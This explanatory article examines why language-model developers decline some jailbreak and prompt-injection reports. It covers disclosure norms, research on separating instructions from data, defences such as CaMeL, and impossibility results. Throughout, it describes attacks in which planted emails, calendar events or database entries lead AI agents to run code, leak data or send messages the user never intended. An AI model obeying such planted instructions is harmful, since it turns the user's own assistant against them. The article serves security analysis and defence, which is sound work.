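# Why developers decline to fix some jailbreak and security reports on language models

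## What happens to a vulnerability report, in ordinary software and in language models

People who find security flaws in software often report them privately to the company that makes it, expecting the company to fix them. Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude and Copilot, receive similar reports but decline to fix some of the flaws. In February 2026, for example, researchers at the browser security company LayerX showed that a single Google Calendar event could lead Anthropic's Claude to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. They rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic took no action and replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model".

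A threat model describes the attackers and attacks a developer intends to defend against. To judge a reply like Anthropic's, it helps to know what normally happens to a report and how often makers of ordinary software give the same answer.

### The life of an ordinary report

Two international standards describe how vendors handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), covers how a vendor deals with outsiders who find flaws in its products. ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers what the vendor does internally with a report. ISO/IEC 29147 defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions in a product that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy". So whether something counts as a vulnerability depends on what the product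 should prevent, and the vendor has a large say in that.

Suppose a researcher discovers that an online shop lets any logged-in customer see any other customer's home address. She reports it to the shop's security team, which acknowledges the report and logs it. An engineer then tries to reproduce the fault by following her steps, so much depends on what she sent. As of early 2025, Google listed a step-by-step explanation of how to reproduce the flaw reliably as one mark of a good report in its reward programme rules, and it paid half the usual amount for a low-quality report.

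Once the engineer has seen the fault, the team rates its severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard maintained by FIRST, an association of security teams. The analyst answers a fixed set of questions about how difficult the attack is, including whether it works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim has to do anything. Other questions cover the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or systems. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. The shop's flaw lets an attacker read data but not change or destroy it, so it would score 6.5 under version 3.1 if the analyst treats the leak as a serious loss of confidentiality.

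The vendor next decides whether to fix the flaw. If it understands the report and chooses not to act, the report gets the status "won't fix". Otherwise developers find the faulty code, correct it and test the correction. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, published by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and vendors, adapts this sequence from ISO/IEC 30111. It describes the remedy as "ideally a software patch" but allows other remedies.

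When the patch is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory, a notice to users that lists which versions contain the flaw, how serious it is and what to install. The advisory usually includes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The researcher can then publish her own account.

### Silence in exchange for a patch

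In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. The period of silence is called the embargo, and 90 days is a common limit. Google Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, states its terms in every report it sends. If a fix reaches users within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix; otherwise, it publishes at the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows a vendor up to 14 more days if its patch is nearly ready, and shortens the limit to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025, the team began a trial of announcing within about a week that a report exists, giving the vendor, product and dates but withholding the technical details (Willis, 2025).

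Some organisations now want shorter embargoes. Anthropic uses its models to search other people's software for flaws. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces its 90-day deadline, for reports made from January 2027, with 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. AI tools speed up attackers too. CPO Magazine describes public and private organisations considering major overhauls of how they fix and report flaws, because they expect attackers to find them at "machine speed".

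Many vendors also pay outsiders for reports of flaws, through programmes called bug bounties. According to BSA, a trade association of software companies, these programmes typically require researchers to withhold publication until the vendor has developed, tested and released a remedy. Under Google's early-2025 rules, the standard reward for a flaw that let an attacker run code on its most sensitive servers was $101,010. An exceptional report, which included both an analysis of the root cause and a proposed patch or effective mitigation, earned 50% more. Only the first person to report a given flaw qualified. Google said it would fix bugs in a sensible timeframe and asked for reasonable advance notice in return.

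All of this assumes a discrete defect and a patch that closes it. An embargo protects users because a patch is on its way, and a deadline puts pressure on a vendor because the vendor can meet it by shipping a patch. A bounty for the first finder makes sense only if the programme can tell whether two people have found the same flaw. ISO/IEC 30111 makes the same assumption when it recommends that vendors set a target schedule for developing remedies and guard against premature disclosure of potential vulnerabilities "before they are fixed". The next edition, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, is still a working draft, and its abstract again describes how organisations should "process and remediate" what people report to them.

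### Declining to fix is normal

Many flaws in ordinary software never get patched. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, written for conventional software, has a section headed "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix". In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises researchers that it will address, "to the extent feasible", the ordinary security flaws they find in its websites and systems.

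Security managers use "residual risk" for the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place. Risk acceptance is a decision to live with a known residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. A company that never read a report has overlooked the risk, not accepted it. A junior engineer who closes the report to clear a backlog lacks the authority to accept the risk for the company. ISO/IEC 30111 accordingly recommends that a vendor give some role, preferably in management, the authority to make decisions about vulnerability handling.

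Google's early-2025 rules include clear cases where the company accepted a known risk. Some Google links forward the visitor to another site, which a fraudster can use to make a bad link look respectable. Google judged that the benefits of a small number of well-monitored links of this kind outweigh the risk, so a report about one would typically earn nothing. Google gave a different reason for accepting attacks that log users out of a website against their will. It said that no single website can prevent them because of the design of cookies, the small files browsers use to keep people logged in. Developers now make a similar argument about language models, that the weakness belongs to the underlying technology and one company cannot fix it alone.

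The precedent has limits. Google listed both flaws among "common low-risk issues", and an unwanted logout wastes a few seconds of the user's time, whereas the calendar event gave an attacker control of a computer. Users also bear most of the risk when a vendor accepts a flaw, and they may not know about it. One goal of disclosure in ISO/IEC 29147 is to give users enough information to evaluate the risk themselves, and a vendor can serve that goal even when it has no patch.

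### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The language model reports discussed here concern two kinds of attack that people often confuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its developer built safeguards to block. A prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The injection is direct when the user types the text and indirect when the text arrives in a web page, email or file, in which case the user is the victim. For each attack, it helps to ask who carries it out, whom it harms and which boundary it crosses.

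| | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The user | The user | An outsider who controls something the model reads |
| Who suffers? | Mostly people outside the conversation | Mostly the company that runs the application | The user |
| Which boundary? | Between what the model can produce and what its developer allows | Between the company's instructions and the user's input | Between outside content and the user's own commands |

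A user who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has jailbroken it. The user wanted the answer and has lost nothing, nobody has broken into anything, and the possible victims are strangers.

John Russell, a security engineer, reported four problems in Microsoft's Copilot. According to TecnetOne, they included direct injections that exposed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company places ahead of the conversation. When the user types the injection, only the company has anything to lose, and perhaps not much. Microsoft answered that the reports did not qualify as vulnerabilities.

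The calendar event is an indirect injection. The attacker wrote the event, and when the victim asked Claude to look at recent events and deal with them, Claude treated the event's contents as part of the request. The damage could be severe because the extensions involved, which connect Claude to other programs, run with full privileges on the user's machine.

Companies sort reports along these lines. In its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft normally pays nothing for prompt injections that have no security impact "on users other than the attacker", so the exclusion depends entirely on who is harmed. Anthropic takes security flaws through one channel and asks people to send jailbreaks to a separate safety address. The separation makes some sense because CVSS measures harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems, and the nerve-agent answer may damage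 none of them. An analyst applying CVSS faithfully could score that answer near zero, even though it is far more dangerous than a leaked address.

Indirect injection fits the scoring system better, though still awkwardly. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports a score of 10 out of 10, which LayerX, the finder, assigned itself. CVSS reserves a perfect 10 for flaws that need no action from the victim, but according to The Decoder, the attack began with an ordinary request from the user, after which no confirmation dialog appeared. The scoring rules were not written with such requests in mind, and reasonable analysts could differ on whether making one counts as taking part in the attack. Anthropic instead drew the boundary at the user's choice to install the extensions and let them run without asking permission. A score of 10 is compatible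 with that reply, since the score measures how bad the attack is where the conditions for it exist, and Anthropic's point was that users create those conditions.

### How model flaws strain the process

The first difficulty is reproducing the flaw. The online shop leaks an address every time someone follows the steps, but a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same text can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Developers therefore measure a flaw as a rate. When Anthropic tested a browser extension for Claude in August 2025, injections worked in 23.6% of the test cases run without protections, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AI browser extensions?* (2025). That figure is too old to be a good guide to current models, but developers still report results in this form.

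An attack that works only some of the time is hard to confirm by hand. Suppose it works one time in ten and attempts are independent. An engineer who tries it five times has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of never seeing it succeed, and may well conclude that the report is wrong. Repairs are hard to check for the same reason. Even if a repair did nothing, twenty attempts would all fail about 12% of the time.

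The "defect" in a language model is often a tendency it acquired in training, so no engineer can point to a line of code to repair. The developer can retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs, which may make the attack succeed less often. The developer can also restrict what the model can access, which limits the damage when an attack succeeds. Many specialists doubt that a complete repair for prompt injection currently exists. At a conference in June 2026, a researcher from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

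Even so, some injections go through the whole ordinary process. In 2026 the security firm Varonis linked three weaknesses in Copilot, one of them specific to language models, into an attack that stole data. Microsoft assigned the chain a number, CVE-2026-42824, rated it critical and issued a patch, according to CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain*. Engineers could patch it because blocking one step of a chain stops the whole attack. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* makes the fair point that the patch closed one path but left in place the architecture that made it possible. The obvious way to block the calendar attack would be to require confirmation before any code runs, but Anthropic answered, in effect, that the users at risk had already waived that step.

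Flaws are also difficult to count in a language model. Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report, which is easy to follow when each vulnerability has its own place in the code. If two researchers use different wording to get the same behaviour from a model, they may have found one flaw or two, and a programme that pays only the first finder has to decide which.

One flaw may also affect several companies' models. Varonis found another chain in Copilot, which Microsoft scored at 8.8 and patched on its own servers. The technique may work on other AI models, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Sometimes a single product involves two vendors. In the rules of a bounty for its AI products, Microsoft tells finders to report flaws in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw common to several AI services to report it to each one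 separately.

Ordinary software products also share flaws, usually because they contain the same piece of code. The people who maintain that code can fix it once, and everyone else installs the new version. Separately trained models may share a weakness without sharing any code, so each developer has to find its own defence, if it decides to act at all. An embargo then has no natural end, because one company may block the attack within a week while another declines the report. A researcher who publishes after the first company's fix also tells attackers what to try on the second company's model.

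## Why prompt injection may have no complete fix

Separately trained models share a weakness to prompt injection because they all take in text in the same way. Some developers cite this when they turn down reports, and their case rests on an argument in four steps:

1. A model receives its instructions and the data it should work on as one sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software splits text.
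2. Nothing inside the model enforces the difference between instructions and data.
3. Training makes the model less likely to obey the wrong text, but does not make it unable to.
4. An attacker can keep trying.

If all of this is true, filters and training can reduce the risk of prompt injection, but a residual risk will remain.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, give an example with no attacker. They set up a small model, Phi-3, as an email client and told it to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. In one email, Daniel, who was planning a team event, asked a colleague to reply with the subject "Confirm". The model sent the confirmation itself. It had received the developer's rules, the user's request and Daniel's email as a single text, and it followed a request meant for Daniel's colleague.

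The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that outsiders could attack real applications through indirect prompt injection.

### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

Databases once had a similar problem. Many websites look up customers by inserting the visitor's input into a command written in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In an attack called SQL injection, the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name. The database may run it, which lets the visitor read or delete everyone's records.

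The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's input separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so the input can only be a value. If a visitor types a malicious command into a search for customers, the database looks for a customer with that text as their name. This works for every input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

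David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in the NCSC's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can wrap an email in tags that mark it as data, which helps, but the tags are also text, and the model may ignore them.

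David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy, an older security problem in which an outsider tricks a program into using its special privileges on their behalf. Engineers can normally fix this by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no such fix is available for them. He advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, to limit the damage a confused model can do, and to consider not using a model where they cannot tolerate that risk.

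He says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. This is an engineer's judgement rather than a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar, who are independent researchers, attempt a proof in their preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026).

A model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then repeatedly mixes the vectors together. Suppose an observer picks one vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally common. The best possible guesser is wrong with probability

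½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of vectors are, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they do not overlap at all. The guesser is never wrong only if TV is exactly 1. In a standard model the word "send" starts out as the same vector whether the user or a stranger wrote it, so the groups overlap. The authors add that no finite amount of training can certify how a model will treat the infinitely many ways of encoding the same content. They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

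The theorem is narrower than this sounds. The vectors change as the model mixes in context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for the later vectors, which matter most, instead of deriving it. They say nobody can guarantee that a model's decisions about refusing requests or using tools will never depend on how someone has encoded the same content, but that is a very demanding requirement. A model that obeyed a plain instruction but failed to understand a scrambled version of it would violate the requirement, even though this would not help an attacker. The absence of a guarantee also does not mean that a working attack exists. Pant and colleagues make an important exception for systems in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow.

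### Measuring the separation

Whether models keep instructions and data apart is partly an empirical question. Zverev and colleagues test this with a task, some data and a short unrelated instruction, called a probe. They run the model once with the probe among the instructions, where the model should obey it, and once with the probe among the data, where it should not. In their formal definition, the separation score is the average difference between the model's outputs in the two positions. A model that joined instructions and data into a single text would score zero.

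The full distribution of a model's outputs is impossible to compute, so the researchers insert a probe and check whether its answer appears in the output. In one example, the task is to judge whether a statement about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", would almost never appear in an analysis of the product launch, so its presence shows that the model answered the probe. Of the probes that the model answers when they are placed in the instructions, the practical score is the share that it does not answer when they are placed in the data.

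Across 9,160 such items, no model separated instructions from data well. Better prompts and further training either made little difference or made the models less useful. The experiment tested only models from 2024 and earlier, and its probes were harmless. An assistant that answers a stray question about crows may be doing what the user would like. Still, the experiment supports the claim that nothing in a standard model enforces the distinction between instructions and data, since a model that enforced it would ignore the question about crows every time.

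A model could in principle have such a mechanism built in. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector of every data token through a fixed angle at the first step of the computation, so that a token in the data gets a different vector from the same token in the instructions. The surrounding software decides what counts as data according to where it came from, so an attacker cannot change the label through the wording of the text.

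The researchers tested the design on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Separation scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary versions of the same models, mostly without loss of usefulness. The average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. They deliberately left out training against attacks, so a version with such training might do better.

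ASIDE shows that the lack of separation between instructions and data is a design choice. But the model still has to learn from examples how to treat text labelled as data, and it learns only a tendency, so it sometimes follows a planted instruction that is clearly labelled as data. A parameterised query, by contrast, leaves the database no way to run the visitor's input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, with the qualification "if attainable".

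### What training and filters achieve

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their methods to each one. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

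Two defences that rely on careful prompt wording let through as little as 1% of the attacks in a standard test set, but over 95% of the adapted attacks. For one model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of the four filters, which are separate models that try to detect malicious text, three failed more than 90% of the time and the other failed 71% of the time. The team also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who together beat the defences in every scenario. On a subset where the team directly compared the participants with an automated attack, the automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

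These figures don't measure how often ordinary attackers succeed. The team wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break a defence at all. It assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and its automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Their results show, however, that a low failure rate against a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence of safety.

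Later models do better but not perfectly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted only if it made the model do something harmful without any sign of it in the final answer to the user. Every model failed at least sometimes, and the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a developer's choices can make a model many times harder to attack. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the organisers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not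 as an estimate of real-world success rates.

In a more recent paper, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test cases containing injections on each of five models. Without any defence outside the model, GPT-4.1 obeyed the injections in 36.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in none. They warn against taking GPT-5.5's result to mean that it is immune. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues found misleading.

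OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. The Atlas browser includes an agent that can click, type and send messages in the user's accounts. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack this agent. The attacker tests an injection in a simulator, then refines it based on the agent's reaction, including its private reasoning. In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

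OpenAI then retrains the agent on the attacks that worked and starts again. The company says it had already delivered a retrained model to all Atlas users. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses before criminals do, but if training only changes probabilities, one would expect each round to leave weaknesses for the next to find. OpenAI acknowledges this limit when it calls deterministic guarantees "challenging". The company has an interest in lowering expectations of its browser agent, but the admission doesn't help sell it. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* treated the admission as a reason to doubt the whole idea of AI agents.

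Filters also struggle to catch attacks that resemble legitimate messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one that outside researchers reported in 2025. The planted email read like ordinary office correspondence, and the attack worked half the time in testing. To catch such an email, a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without access to the facts that would expose it.

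### A thousand hostile emails

A small failure rate matters more than it seems to, because attackers can repeat themselves at almost no cost. Suppose that an assistant reads a user's email and can also send email. An attacker plants an instruction to forward private documents, and the assistant obeys such instructions 1% of the time. If it meets 1,000 hostile emails and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

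1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

which is above 99.99%. On average, ten of the emails succeed. The attacker might send all 1,000 to one person or one each to 1,000 people.

If better training cuts the rate to one in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is still 63%. At one in 10,000, it is about 10%. Training therefore improves safety, but a developer needs enormous improvements to withstand attacks on this scale. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes of filters that detect 99% of injections that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

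Tests cannot easily rule out rates this low. GPT-5.5 had no failures in 949 cases, but that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.4%, even against the attacks in that benchmark. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 emails succeeds is about 98%.

The calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real attempts are not independent. If a model reliably ignores a particular email, sending it 1,000 times achieves nothing. But attackers change their wording and learn from failures. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and no model reached a point where attacks stopped succeeding. David C recommends that defenders log what the model tries to do, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to perfect an injection, and the failed ones may expose him.

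Now suppose the developer removes the assistant's ability to send email. The model still obeys about ten of the 1,000 hostile messages, but none of them can make the assistant email a document, because it has no tool for sending one. That remains true even if the attacker sends a million emails or invents a much better attack.

The assistant could still mislead the user, for example by leaving an urgent message out of a summary. If it can open web pages, the address it requests could carry private information to the attacker's site, so the developer has to prevent that as well. The assistant is also less useful because it can no longer reply to anyone. The developer could let it draft replies for the user to send, but then safety depends on the user reading each draft carefully.

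### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

The best reply to the structural argument accepts that models can be confused and puts the security outside the model. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a system that limits who can direct an assistant's actions without taking away its abilities. It builds on an earlier idea from Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022.

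Willison explains how CaMeL would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program with three steps: get the last email, extract Bob's address from it, and send a reminder to that address.
2. A piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planner.
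3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns Bob's address. The interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag to the address, recording that it came from an email that a stranger may have written. CaMeL's authors call such tags capabilities. They also record who may read each piece of data.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks the tag against a security policy. If the policy allows sending only to trusted recipients and the address is unknown, the interpreter asks the user first.

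Suppose the last email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The instruction has no effect, because the planner wrote the program before anything fetched the email, and the program has no step for forwarding a mailbox. The attacker's only remaining option is to fool the second model into returning his address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no protection against this, and the check in the final step is meant to catch it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the more general point that even an agent that never follows a stranger's instructions can do harm if a stranger supplies the recipient or the amount.

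CaMeL comes close to a parameterised query because it fixes the structure of the task before any untrusted text arrives. Untrusted text can still influence which branch of the program runs, if the planner wrote a branch that depends on it, but it cannot add a step. CaMeL does not make either of its models harder to confuse. The guarantee comes from the interpreter, the sort of external mechanism that Pant and colleagues exempt from their theorem.

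### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving simulated email, banking, chat and travel bookings, with attacks hidden in the data. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the scores from the CaMeL paper. The assistant completed 77% of tasks with provable security when using CaMeL, compared with 84% without the defence. A loss of seven percentage points seems modest in return for a guarantee.

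Other researchers have found a much greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival system and compares it with CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The comparison comes from a competitor that had to adapt CaMeL's published code, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With security policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack and its usefulness collapsed. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. The paper also reports that a newer design called RANDORI achieves near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness, which would be important if others can reproduce it.

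How many tasks agents fail to complete because of CaMeL seems to depend heavily on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, used a different benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planner has to write a working program without seeing the data it will handle, and stronger models are plausibly better at that. If the trend continues, the reduction will shrink as models improve, though five models are few to base a trend on.

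The same researchers found a gap in the guarantee. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications from a database in which someone had planted an instruction. The first two agents correctly handled the database's contents as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. An extended version of CaMeL closes this gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On an agent-to-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and 0.0% with the extension.

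Designs of this kind may be unable to handle other cases. One AgentDojo task asks the assistant to pay a bill by following what a document says. The user has made the document an instruction, so techniques that separate documents from instructions cannot help if the document is malicious. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that several independently designed systems share much the same few remaining failures, and attributes them to a "semantic limit of information-flow defences". The calendar attack on Claude was similar, since the victim had asked Claude to act on recent events.

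The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write the security policies and keep them up to date, and that users who face constant requests for approval soon approve everything. When a security guarantee relies on the user's approval, it depends on how carefully the user considers each request.

### Keeping three powers apart

A developer can also limit the damage without rebuilding the assistant around a planner and an interpreter. In June 2025, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect the user's secrets and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. For example, an agent that browses the web without access to the user's accounts has no private data to leak, and one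 that reads private email but has no way to send information out cannot pass the contents to an attacker.

Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison's *Prompt injection* series covered in November 2025. An agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule is broader than Willison's because it covers agents that delete files or make payments as well as those that leak secrets. Claude had all three properties in the calendar attack, since it read an outsider's event and could run code with full privileges.

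OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its own products. An attacker needs a way to influence the agent and an action that becomes dangerous under the attacker's control, so the company concentrates on the action. When ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in a conversation to a third party, a separate check either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission. Atlas has the same check when it opens web pages. Even so, in December 2025 OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts whenever the task allowed it.

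The NCSC post repeats a stricter rule from social media. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to those that person would have. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the user would let the stranger do. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A group from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere also gives up capability for security. According to Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, the group's designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", although that ability is much of what makes agents attractive.

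These restrictions are also easy to get wrong. In experiments by Singh and Srinivasa, a coding agent did small jobs, some of which required uploading a report to an approved service. When the researchers cut off the agent's network access, they observed no harm from any attack, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in a pilot and 12 of 24 in a larger test, because it could no longer upload anything. They then let a trusted program deliver requests to the approved service for the agent. This restored the uploads but also allowed attacks to steal secrets again, because the program checked where a request was going but not what it contained. A check on the contents stopped the attacks in the pilot, but two attacks got past it in the larger test. The study was small and used a single model, but any developer who wants an agent to send legitimate reports has to leave open the kind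 of channel that an attacker wants to use.

On this evidence, the claim that prompt injection has no complete fix is well supported for today's models but too strong for the products built on them. No developer can currently promise that its model will never obey a planted instruction. But a developer can often prevent a model that obeys one from sending a file, moving money or running code, if it is willing to sell an assistant that does less or asks permission more often. (Jailbreaks are harder to contain this way, because the harm often lies in the text the model produces.) Keeping the assistant useful may be a good reason to let it take such actions, but that is a commercial judgement about the product. If a developer responds to a report by saying that nobody has solved prompt injection, it has explained why the model obeyed the attacker, but not why it gave the model enough access to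 do so much damage.

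## Why jailbreaks are reduced rather than eliminated

CaMeL protects an assistant by letting only the user give it instructions. This does nothing against a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to follow some of the user's instructions and refuse others.

The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is legitimate. A consultant hired to test a hospital's network and a criminal planning to break into it and extort money may both ask a model, in exactly the same words, for help getting into the same kind of server. Anthropic writes that the legitimate and harmful versions of such tasks are separated by context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The model usually receives only text, and anyone can type that they have permission.

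Some requests reveal a motive, but attackers can leave it out. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of someone who asks how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. Without the words "to shoot a crowd", a hunter might ask the same question.

Jailbreaks are also hard to eliminate because the same request can be phrased in so many ways. FAR.AI's researchers collected 67 techniques for disguising or reframing a request, mostly from public sources, and calculated that people could combine them in more than 100 million ways. A developer can train a model to refuse a sample of these combinations, but has to rely on that training to generalize to the rest.

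### What the impossibility results prove

Several groups have tried to prove that no developer can block every jailbreak. Their theorems depend on assumptions that matter a great deal when a developer cites the general conclusion.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part:

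P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that its ill-behaved and well-behaved parts assign to the same text. The weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt is α. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights. If the prompt is far more typical of the ill-behaved part than of the well-behaved part, the model continues as the ill-behaved part would.

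The speed of this shift depends on β, which measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of about

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences that makes the model behave about as badly as its ill-behaved part, to within ε on a scale from −1 to 1.

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. In experiments with Meta's Llama models, the researchers estimated ln 1/α at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20. If ln 1/α is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the ill-behaved part has a weight of about two in a billion, but the formula gives a prompt of only 2.4 sentences. If more training made that part a thousand times rarer, the prompt would grow to 3.1 sentences. The researchers also conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish from good, which would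 shorten the prompt.

The theorem applies only if the model has an ill-behaved part with a weight above zero. If a model never learned how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, no prompt can retrieve the method. The two parts must also remain distinguishable as the text gets longer. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such parts from a real model, so they trained separate models as stand-ins and tested attitudes such as agreeableness, one sentence at a time. Making a model disagreeable for a sentence is very different from getting a complete and correct weapons procedure out of it. The theorem also describes a model without outside protection. A developer could limit the length of prompts, which Wolf and colleagues say might help in theory, or put a filter in front of the model.

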